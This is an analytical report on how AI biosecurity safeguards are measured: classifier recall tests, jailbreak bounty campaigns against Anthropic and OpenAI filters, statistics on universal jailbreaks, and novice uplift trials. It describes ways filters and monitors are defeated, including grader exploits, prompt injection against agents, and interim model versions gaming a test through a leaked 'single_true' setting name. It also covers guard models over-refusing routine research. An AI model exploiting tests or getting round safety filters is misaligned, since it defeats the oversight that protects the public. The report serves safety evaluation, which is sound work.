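The other two, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, refused 14 and 11 of the 40 routine tasks. LatchBio gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of about 28%, but the figures in the table imply 52%, so the 28% must be a mistake or a different measure.

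Llama Guard 4 had the best recall, flagging 25 of 33 threats (Wilson interval 59% to 87%). It also refused 22 routine tasks, and the interval for that refusal rate is 40% to 69%. Its Youden's J is about 0.21, with an interval of about −0.01 to 0.40 when calculated from the other two intervals. The test therefore doesn't quite rule out that Llama Guard 4 is no more likely to flag threats than routine research.

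Shieldstral seems to do even worse than chance. It gives each text a score, and LatchBio calculated the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen routine task. This probability, the AUC, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Shieldstral's was 0.41. There were so few tasks that a standard formula gives a wide confidence interval, about 0.28 to 0.54, so the result below 0.5 may be due to chance. But a high AUC is very unlikely, and without one, no threshold can separate threats from routine tasks well.

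LatchBio also looked at the reasons in the guards' outputs, which recall doesn't measure. Across the repeated trials, Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to threats. It mostly flagged the threats as abuse of a code interpreter, apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. Its recall, 25 out of 33 on this test, could therefore drop sharply on threats written in ordinary prose.

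Names also seem to cause some of the guards' errors. Five of the six refused a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the guards associate these diseases with danger regardless of the task. Shieldstral gave its highest danger score to a routine toolkit for engineering Salmonella. Llama Guard 4 allowed the same toolkit, even though it refused more routine work than any other guard at its normal setting.

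The gpt-oss-safeguard model judged the threats harmless in 84% of trials, even though its reasoning mentioned dual use in at least two thirds of all trials. WildGuard sometimes gave no verdict, and when the input contained long genetic sequences, it could repeat a phrase over and over or invent more sequence. A tester then has to decide whether to count a missing verdict as a miss, count it as a flag or exclude the case. With 33 threats, each such decision changes recall by three percentage points.

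LatchBio chose tasks whose danger is not obvious, and most of these guards were built for general safety rather than biology. The results are good evidence against relying on the guards, as LatchBio configured them, to catch this kind of threat. LatchBio warns against using the results to judge the large developers' complete systems, which add output classifiers and other checks.

### One set of prompts for 52 models

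If every system gets the same examples, any difference in scores must come from the systems or from chance. SecureBio used the BioTIER benchmark to test 52 models from ten developers, the oldest from 2022. Specialists wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts and then approved them by consensus over three rounds.

On the 398 prompts that models should refuse from the public, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. On the 144 harmless prompts, almost every model answered nearly all of them, and the lowest score was 75%. The most cautious models refused more of these, but mostly those close to the boundary of risk. SecureBio concludes that developers can make a model safer without an equal loss of usefulness.

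That conclusion holds for BioTIER's harmless prompts, but other tests are less reassuring. Llama Guard 4 refused 55% of LatchBio's routine research tasks, and Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every case in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. A set of 144 prompts can't represent everything that doctors and biologists ask.

Differences in definitions help explain why Astra scored lower on BioTIER with its safeguards on than in OpenAI's own tests without filters, even though filters should make the system safer. On BioTIER, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's responses were safe for 99.8% of severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use prompts.

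OpenAI and SecureBio define success differently. OpenAI counts a response as safe if it stays within its policy, which can include a general answer without usable detail. SecureBio's BioTIER counts a response as a success only if it is blocked outright or a jury of models judges that it does not substantively answer the question. An accurate but general reply may therefore be a success for OpenAI and a failure for SecureBio. The prompts also differ, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

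Astra answered 17.1% of the prompts it should have refused, which is about 68 prompts if SecureBio used all 398. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse vary considerably in risk, so someone would have to read Astra's answers to turn the 17.1% into a miss rate for hazardous content.

### Who decides what is hazardous

Experts who read the answers seldom find a clean division between hazardous and harmless ones. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 15 specialists rated a model's answers to 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats. The group included microbiologists, biosecurity experts and people who study covert operations. Each specialist rated about 200 to 400 answers on five scales: accuracy, completeness, novelty,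 how likely a user would be to accept the answer, and how hazardous the answer would be if it became public.

Before the rating began, the researchers removed nonsensical answers, including a few in which the model had mistaken the bacterium Brucella for Brussels sprouts. This makes sense when the aim is to judge how dangerous the model is. A filter test, however, needs a rule for labelling answers that are on a dangerous subject but wrong. Releasing such an answer counts as a miss if the label depends on the subject, but may not if it depends on whether the answer would help anyone.

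To calculate recall from ratings like these, the tester has to choose the rating at which an answer counts as hazardous. Suppose a filter catches 78 of the 80 answers that experts rate clearly dangerous and 10 of the 20 that they rate borderline. The same filter has a recall of 98% if borderline answers don't count as hazardous and 88% if they do.

Experts can make the test more consistent by agreeing on a cut-off, as OpenAI's did when they calibrated their labels, but the test may still be consistently too strict or too lenient. OpenAI concedes that experts have not reached full consensus on dual-use technology and that its policy may sometimes conflict with their assessments, so some high-risk content could get out. It considers this risk acceptable because the policy leans towards refusing too much. During the red-teaming of ChatGPT agent, 16 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal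 thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the problem in some cases and decided in others that the content was allowed. Those decisions are defensible, but they mean that the content no longer counts as a miss.

OpenAI used one of its older models, o1-preview, instead of experts to grade the accuracy of long answers about biological risk. It compared the model's grades with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the marking scheme in response. Errors by a safety grader matter more as scores approach 100%. If Astra's real rate of unsafe responses to severe prompts were 0.4% and the grader recognised only half of them, the reported rate would be 0.2%. The published score would be close to the true one, but there would be twice as many failures as reported.

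### Topics, leaks and new versions

Overall recall can also hide a topic in which the filter performs poorly. A filter that catches every hazard in nine topics and half the hazards in a tenth has a recall of 95% if the test contains the same number of hazards from each topic. People looking for a weakness will focus on the tenth. SecureBio sorted its prompts by topic and found "specific and stark topical gaps" in current safeguards, which an overall refusal rate would not have revealed.

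These tests leave out chemistry. BioTIER has no chemical prompts yet, though SecureBio plans to add them, along with prompts in languages other than English. OpenAI's two recall figures for ChatGPT agent concern biology, and the topic classifier screened only for biology. OpenAI prioritized biological evaluations because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. The filter for GPT-5.6 covers both fields, but OpenAI labels the recall figures "biology" and gives none for chemistry. A good score on virus prompts is weak evidence that a classifier will catch content about nerve agents, because the two fields differ in vocabulary, materials and the line between legitimate and dangerous work.

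Test designers sometimes replace notorious pathogens with harmless relatives so that the test itself isn't dangerous, but this creates a subtler gap between the test and the real hazard. Ackerman and colleagues point out that public writing about a controlled pathogen contains less practical laboratory detail, and more history of its use as a weapon, than writing about a harmless relative. A model trained on that writing may therefore perform differently on the real agent. The substitution could distort a classifier test even more if the classifier reacts to names, as LatchBio's guards appeared to. The classifier might miss a hazardous method because the organism has a harmless-sounding name, or catch every test item because the names are famous.

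Recall also partly measures memorization if the classifier was trained on the test examples or close variants. The monitor for ChatGPT agent was tested on jailbreaks that its predecessor had missed. Such jailbreaks would be useful for training a better version, but OpenAI does not say whether it trained the monitor on them. SecureBio gives BioTIER only to AI developers and verified researchers who request it, which helps keep the prompts out of public training data but doesn't stop a developer from tuning a model to them.

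Leaks can be hard to foresee. In one of OpenAI's tests of biological ability, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test. A classifier can exploit similar accidents, for instance if all the hazardous examples in a test come from one source and share its formatting.

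Even a well-labelled test measures only the version of the system that was tested. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent before its release, the product appeared to change. It began to answer after a single short step instead of long chains of searching and reasoning, and its scores fell. SecureBio later saw refusals rise in Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google had introduced them in the model's API. The change did not make Gemini refuse more of the harmless BioTIER prompts. Gemini's earlier score therefore understated its later safeguards, whereas the earlier scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 overstated theirs.

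Newer filters are tied even more closely to one model. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which detect patterns in the model's internal calculations as it writes. When a classifier finds a worrying pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Because these patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one, and recall measured on one model does not show what recall will be on another.

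## Red-teaming and adaptive attack tests

A labelled test measures how a filter handles examples its testers chose, but an attacker can try other examples, see which ones fail and adapt. If a filter with 96% recall always misses one style of request, an attacker who discovers that style can get past it every time.

Classifiers can block most attacks on average and still fail against a determined person, as Anthropic's data show. Sharma, Tong and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that red-teamers had written against an early version of their classifiers. A Claude model with refusal training but no classifiers gave a detailed enough answer to about 14% of them. Adding the classifiers cut this to 0.5%, which means they stopped about 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Even so, a few of the red-teamers got answers to most of their target questions.

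*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition with $20,000 in prizes in which people attacked AI agents protected by a range of defences. They could watch the agent's reasoning and revise their approach after each attempt, and they defeated all 40 challenges. The tasks did not involve biology or chemistry, so the result does not estimate how well any hazard filter performs, but it is a good reason to test filters against people who can adapt to them.

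### Measuring how hard a filter is to defeat

The effort needed for a first success, in hours or attempts, is a useful measure, but it is easy to understate because only testers who succeed have a time to report. If ten testers each work for 30 hours and one succeeds at the end, that tester took 30 hours, but the group spent 300 hours for one success. The 300-hour figure is closer to what a typical tester should expect to spend, because the 30-hour figure reflects only the best or luckiest tester.

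Testers can also fix a budget of attempts and measure how often at least one succeeds. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, using automated attackers that converse with the model and adjust their strategy to its answers. In OpenAI's test, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them would pass 90% of the time with a budget of 10 and 37% of the time with a budget of 100.

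If some requests eventually succeed with repeated attempts and others never do, the attack success rate will level off. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, a more patient attacker would do better, by an unknown amount.

OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than earlier models. It considers the result promising because these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training. However, OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, so it tested the model's own refusals and not the filter around the model.

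OpenAI reports results for a fixed number of attempts, though for a different threat. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often instructions hidden in outside content, such as web pages, could redirect an agent towards harmful actions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate per attempt would not, on its own, show how much an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly.

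An attack can get past a filter and still produce a poor answer. Testers therefore compare the answer with what the same model writes when it has no safeguards, and report the share of that quality the attacker recovered. For example, Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. Its accuracy was 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worries them because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's ability less.

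### Anthropic's campaign of January 2025

The campaign that Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in January 2025 took both effort and answer quality into account. Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They had to find one approach that would make a guarded Claude model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report.

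Anthropic estimated from usage logs and a survey that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. Sharma, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

A language model graded each answer against a list of key points from the answers of an unguarded model. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five.

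The result depended heavily on the choice of questions. At the half-detail standard, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A campaign with ten questions as easy as that one might have produced a universal jailbreak.

The red-teamers attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The result showed that classifiers could make attacks much harder, but because the prototype refused so much, the result is weak evidence about any filter practical for everyday use.

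Anthropic also had an improved version that wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested it on a sample of the old prompts, effectively another fixed test set, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. They caution that the result may not be representative, because the red-teamers had written those prompts for the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the new version.

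Sharma, Tong and colleagues relate the results to real harm by considering a scientific process with many steps. The most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, which they treat as a 60% chance of detailed help at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed help with all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration rather than an estimate, and the result is sensitive to what the attacker already knows. Someone who needs help with only five of the ten steps has a 0.6^5, or about 8%, chance of getting detailed help with all five.

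### Later tests of Anthropic's classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four participants had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The system and the questions differed from those in the earlier campaign, so the public test did not contradict that campaign's result, but it did show that the result was little evidence of how a different version would perform.

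Cunningham and colleagues then tested four versions in work published in January 2026. Participants had eight questions, and an answer again passed if it scored at least half as much as an unguarded model's. An attack that passed on at least six questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that passed on all eight | Share of real traffic refused |
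|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% |

The system in the first row has the same basic design as the prototype that nobody fully defeated in the earlier campaign. Its refusal rate was one customers could accept, and red-teamers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each.

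The third row best shows why a clean record does not prove that no universal jailbreak (an attack that passes on every question) exists. In 569,000 attempts, no participant in the reward programme found one. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The production system has the best record, with one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but a single event is very little evidence. If the production system were only as strong as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even if it were only as strong as the system in the first row, that chance would be about 12%. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, some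 of their questions and the protected model. The production system is plausibly the strongest of the four, but the red-teaming alone doesn't establish that.

The one successful attack on the production system took 30 hours to develop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system had gone as long before testers found its first high-risk vulnerability. But if every tester has the same constant chance of success per hour, the full 1,736 hours of testing is a better estimate of the average effort per successful attack. Because there was only one success, the 95% interval is wide, from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

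### OpenAI's campaigns

OpenAI had several teams attack the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent before its release, and their results differed widely. In one campaign, 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to obtain content that counts as dangerous under OpenAI's threat model. They made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. They considered the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had refused too much.

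Sixteen submissions, 9% of the total, exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. The 9% isn't a miss rate, because the red-teamers submitted only the conversations they thought worth reporting, not the attempts they abandoned.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attacks through some layers of defence but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT agent appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, so a failure in that monitoring could compromise the whole system.

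The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched the system between rounds. AISI began with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give AISI the updated system for further testing.

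OpenAI let AISI read the monitor's reasoning and the text of the policy, an advantage ordinary attackers lack. The teams also tested different versions. Even so, if FAR.AI's 40 hours had been the only outside test, OpenAI would have had no record of a complete bypass, although early versions of the product had at least seven.

For Astra, OpenAI relied much more on automated attackers. One measured part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. OpenAI found no material weakening in Astra's resistance to known jailbreaks. It also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that obtained help with developing software exploits, and added mitigations for them.

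These chip-hours can't be converted into human hours. An automated attacker can make far more attempts than a person, but many may be variations on the same idea. OpenAI does not claim that the search was exhaustive. It says some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any deep-learning model, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

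The best-known evidence that this effort is growing comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers models released up to October 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the result of two years of government-led testing. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the answers it obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

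The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older one and more than seven hours on the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

A comparison of two systems is weak evidence of how fast the effort is rising in general. The expert used an already public weakness in the older system but needed a new attack for the newer one, so part of the 40-fold difference comes from whether a published attack happened to work. If someone had published the seven-hour attack the next day, an expert repeating the test might have needed only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the problem.

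Progress has also been uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and AISI often found it much easier to get harmful content on subjects other than biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at AISI, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A developer therefore can't apply the seven-hour figure to another company's model, or to a subject that its own safeguards cover less well.

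AISI also compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097). It attributes stronger safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack.

Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a lone novice but a minor one for an organised group. How much protection it gives also depends on what happens after an attack succeeds. OpenAI believes an attacker would need to use the model for weeks or months to cause severe harm, which would give OpenAI time to detect the activity, ban the account or patch the weakness. When OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, every active red-teamer was flagged for review, and staff banned their accounts. But those red-teamers may not have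 been trying to avoid detection, which a real attacker would have good reason to do.

### What a search without a success shows

A red-team campaign that finds no universal jailbreak provides evidence, and the rule of three gives a first estimate of how strong that evidence is. With no success in 1,736 hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate of success is about one per 580 hours. For the 4,720 hours of the earlier campaign, the limit is about one per 1,600 hours, or one per 1,100 hours if the time spent was at the low end of Anthropic's estimate. These limits assume that each hour has the same, independent chance of success, which is far from true.

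Success probably depends largely on who is doing the testing. If each of the 183 active participants in the first campaign either had or lacked the skill to succeed in the time they spent, the campaign is better described as 183 trials than as 4,720. None succeeded, so up to 1.6% of similar people might have the skill. One such person would be enough, because others could copy a universal jailbreak. The experts who broke the two-stage system show that people outside the sample can be much more capable than those in it. Counting attempts instead of people would not help, because many attempts are small variations of one idea.

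Rewards affect how hard people try and when they stop. In its first campaign, Anthropic paid participants once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve them further. Sharma, Tong and colleagues concede that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues later added a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail. Someone trying to build a weapon would still have a different motive and no deadline.

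The developer's decision about when to stop testing can be just as important. Suppose each round of testing has a 70% chance of finding a weakness in a system, and every patch fixes the reported attack but leaves an equally serious weakness behind. The chance that at least one of four rounds finds nothing is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. A developer who tests until a round finds nothing, and then publishes that round, will probably get a clean result without having made the system safer. Readers need to know how many rounds came before the published one and whether the developer had decided in advance when to stop.

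Testers' access can make a null result stronger or weaker evidence. Anthropic described its system's architecture to participants and told them which answers had passed, help that a real attacker would not get. OpenAI gave AISI even more information. If well-informed testers fail, an outsider with the same skill and time is likely to fail too. But testers limited to an ordinary product and a handful of preset questions may miss weaknesses in another version of the product or in how it handles long tasks.

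Grading mistakes can hide a successful attack. Suppose an attack gets good answers to all eight questions, but the grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers. If its mistakes are independent, the grader will pass all eight only 66% of the time, so a third of real universal jailbreaks would be recorded as partial ones. The same attack would meet Cunningham and colleagues' looser standard, at least six of eight, more than 99% of the time. That makes the looser standard a better basis for deciding whether a system is safe.

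Grading errors can also make failed attacks look successful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers in the first campaign had exploited weaknesses in the grading, some by being very long. These answers were probably much less useful than their scores suggest. The grader also had trouble distinguishing ordinary scientific knowledge from information that would help someone make a weapon, so it could score answers too high or too low. Expert review of the nine best reports would have been more informative than another thousand hours of attempts.

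### Failures that remain after patching

Developers can fix the weaknesses that red-teamers find, but the number of fixes is almost no help in estimating how many weaknesses are left. AISI's seven attacks might have been seven of eight possible attacks or seven of several hundred. Running the old attacks again, as OpenAI did for Astra, shows only whether the developer's fixes for those attacks still work.

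The number of new attacks found in each round would be more informative. If the same team put equal effort into four rounds and found four, two, one and then no new attacks, it would seem to be running out of weaknesses it could find, whereas finding one, two, two and two would give no such sign. OpenAI gives only the total of seven for AISI's four rounds, so readers can't tell which pattern is closer to what happened.

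Developers could also use the capture–recapture method, which estimates the total number of attacks from the overlap between separate teams' findings. Suppose one team finds seven universal attacks on a fixed version of a system and another finds five. If only one attack is on both lists, the estimated total is 7 × 5 / 1, or 35, which leaves 24 that neither team found. If the first team also found all five of the second team's attacks, the estimated total is seven, which leaves none. Even the higher estimate is best treated as a minimum. The developer would also have to decide when two attacks count as the same, and wait until both teams had finished before patching anything.

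Fixing a reported attack doesn't always make the classifiers better. One report from Anthropic's first campaign at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was the error that let users receive text after a flag. Fixing that error removed the problem without improving the classifiers. A developer may also block the exact attack in a report while a slightly different version still works. To check for this, the developer has to let the same testers attack the patched system, preferably with as much time as they had before.

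OpenAI acknowledges that people may discover new universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent after its release. It relies on the difficulty of finding them, the threat of bans, and a programme that pays outside researchers to report them so that it can respond quickly. This is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a jailbreak that someone reports or OpenAI detects, but it offers much less protection against one that its discoverer keeps secret and uses sparingly.

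## Trials of whether AI help changes what people can do

Red-teamers can show that a hazardous answer gets past a filter, but not that the answer lets anyone do something they couldn't have done without it. To measure this added ability, called uplift, researchers give two similar groups of people the same task, let only one group use an AI model, and compare the results.

A filter with higher recall can allow more uplift. Suppose filter A misses four of 100 hazardous answers, and those four repeat facts from a textbook. Filter B misses only one, but that answer solves a problem that has held someone up for months. Filter B has higher recall, 99% against 96%, but its miss helps the user more. A missed answer can even set the user back. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts working for OpenAI tested a version of ChatGPT agent that lacked its usual refusal training, and found incorrect details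 that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

Answers that a filter permits can help a novice a lot. A novice has to learn to keep cells alive and free of contamination before most specialised knowledge is useful, and few filters would block questions about that. Recall doesn't measure this help, because nobody labels it hazardous.

A trial's result also depends on whether the model's filter is on. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 15% with an unfiltered model and 8% with a filtered one. If the filter failed completely, uplift could be ten percentage points. In normal use it is three, because the filter prevents the other seven. A trial needs three groups to measure all of this, and the best-documented trials had only two.

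### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

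Participants used harmless materials in five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and nobody could help them. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is evidence about the harm that could result if a filter failed. The models' refusal training may have led them to decline some requests, but this probably made little difference because the tasks were so innocuous.

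Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate observed without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

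The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5%. But the interval runs from a 26% drop in the likelihood of success to a 162% rise, so the result is consistent with AI help making novices worse and with substantial uplift. Hong and colleagues call the benefit modest, which fits the central estimate but not the upper part of the interval. They also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

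Multiplying the estimate across tasks would be a mistake. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give a ratio of about 2.9, but the model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). It is probably lower partly because fewer people with AI finished assembling the DNA, a task for which the AI models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

Signs that AI helped were clearer for smaller steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.025). However, the researchers tested four tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and four independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 19% of the time. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. People who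 get further in eight weeks might finish if they had longer, and a real attacker would not be limited to eight weeks.

### Failing to find a large effect

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". Whether a result can support such a statement depends on how the researchers test it, as OpenAI's quizzes for ChatGPT agent illustrate.

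OpenAI tested a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on, so the quizzes measure the uplift that remains with those safeguards in place. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. After at least a day of practice with ChatGPT agent, they took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines but no language model and one with ChatGPT agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. The group sizes suggest that people who took one quiz without ChatGPT agent took the other with it, so each row of the table compares different people.

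| Quiz | Average without ChatGPT agent | Average with ChatGPT agent | Difference in points (95% interval) | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | 5.8 (−3 to 15) | about 0.26 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 (−13 to 11) | about −0.03 |

OpenAI published the averages and group sizes, and the last two columns follow from them and their confidence intervals. Cohen's d expresses a difference relative to how much people's scores vary:

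d = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation of the scores.

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6, which it calls large. It then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. It concluded from these results that ChatGPT agent did not have a large effect on people's ability to answer the questions.

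A high p-value in a test like this means that the data do not show an effect above 0.6. It does not establish that the effect is below 0.6, let alone that it is small. A study with five people in each group would usually fail to show a large effect even if there were one, because its results would be too imprecise.

Showing that an effect is small requires an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would worry them, and test whether the data contradict the assumption that the true effect is at least that large. The standard version, two one-sided tests, checks a margin in each direction. For safety, only the upper margin matters, and the study passes if the 95% upper limit on the effect falls below it. Medical researchers use the same one-sided test in non-inferiority trials to show that a new drug is no more than a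 set amount worse than an old one.

With a margin of 0.6, the reversed test uses the same data and boundary as OpenAI's test, so its p-value is 1 minus the published value, or about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The upper limits on d are about 0.61 for abrin and 0.34 for anthrax. The anthrax quiz therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion, while the abrin quiz is borderline.

Neither quiz shows that the effect is small. On the abrin quiz, an effect just under 0.6 would raise the average score from about 45% to 58%, and whether that would be acceptable is a matter of judgment. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 35 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.6, and about 310 per group for the same chance of ruling out 0.2.

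OpenAI also cites the quizzes as evidence that users are unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge from separately harmless answers. This evidence is weak because a one-hour quiz gives people no chance to collect answers over many sessions. The quizzes also don't show what kept the scores down, which could have been the filter (whose second stage had a recall of 83.8% on hard cases), the model's own refusals, its mistakes or the time limit. A third group with an unfiltered model would have helped to separate these causes.

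The laboratory trial's results are mixed under the same reversed test. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to 7. That rules out a gain of 15 points, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped lead the trial, uses in its commentary as an example of a larger uplift. However, because the completion rate without AI was so low, the trial cannot rule out that AI doubles it. The trial is therefore reassuring about whether most novices can now do this work, but much less so about whether the small number who succeed could double.

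### Novices at a computer, with safeguards on

AI help made a much bigger difference on written and programming tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight biosecurity-relevant question sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several leading mid-2025 models, with safeguards in place, and check the models' answers against each other.

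Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a little more than threefold. The "4.16× more accurate" in the paper's abstract is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%.

AI did not help on a long virology design task. Participants averaged 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information, and AI helps someone who already has the right paper much less.

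Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" such use. The 89.6% figure is not a miss rate, partly because the researchers used language models to analyse what participants had written, so someone who never mentioned safeguards would count as having had no difficulty. The safeguards may also have been working as designed, since models often answer standard biology benchmark questions, as GPT-5 did in SecureBio's tests. An answer that a developer's policy permits does not count as a miss for its filter, even if it helps the user a lot.

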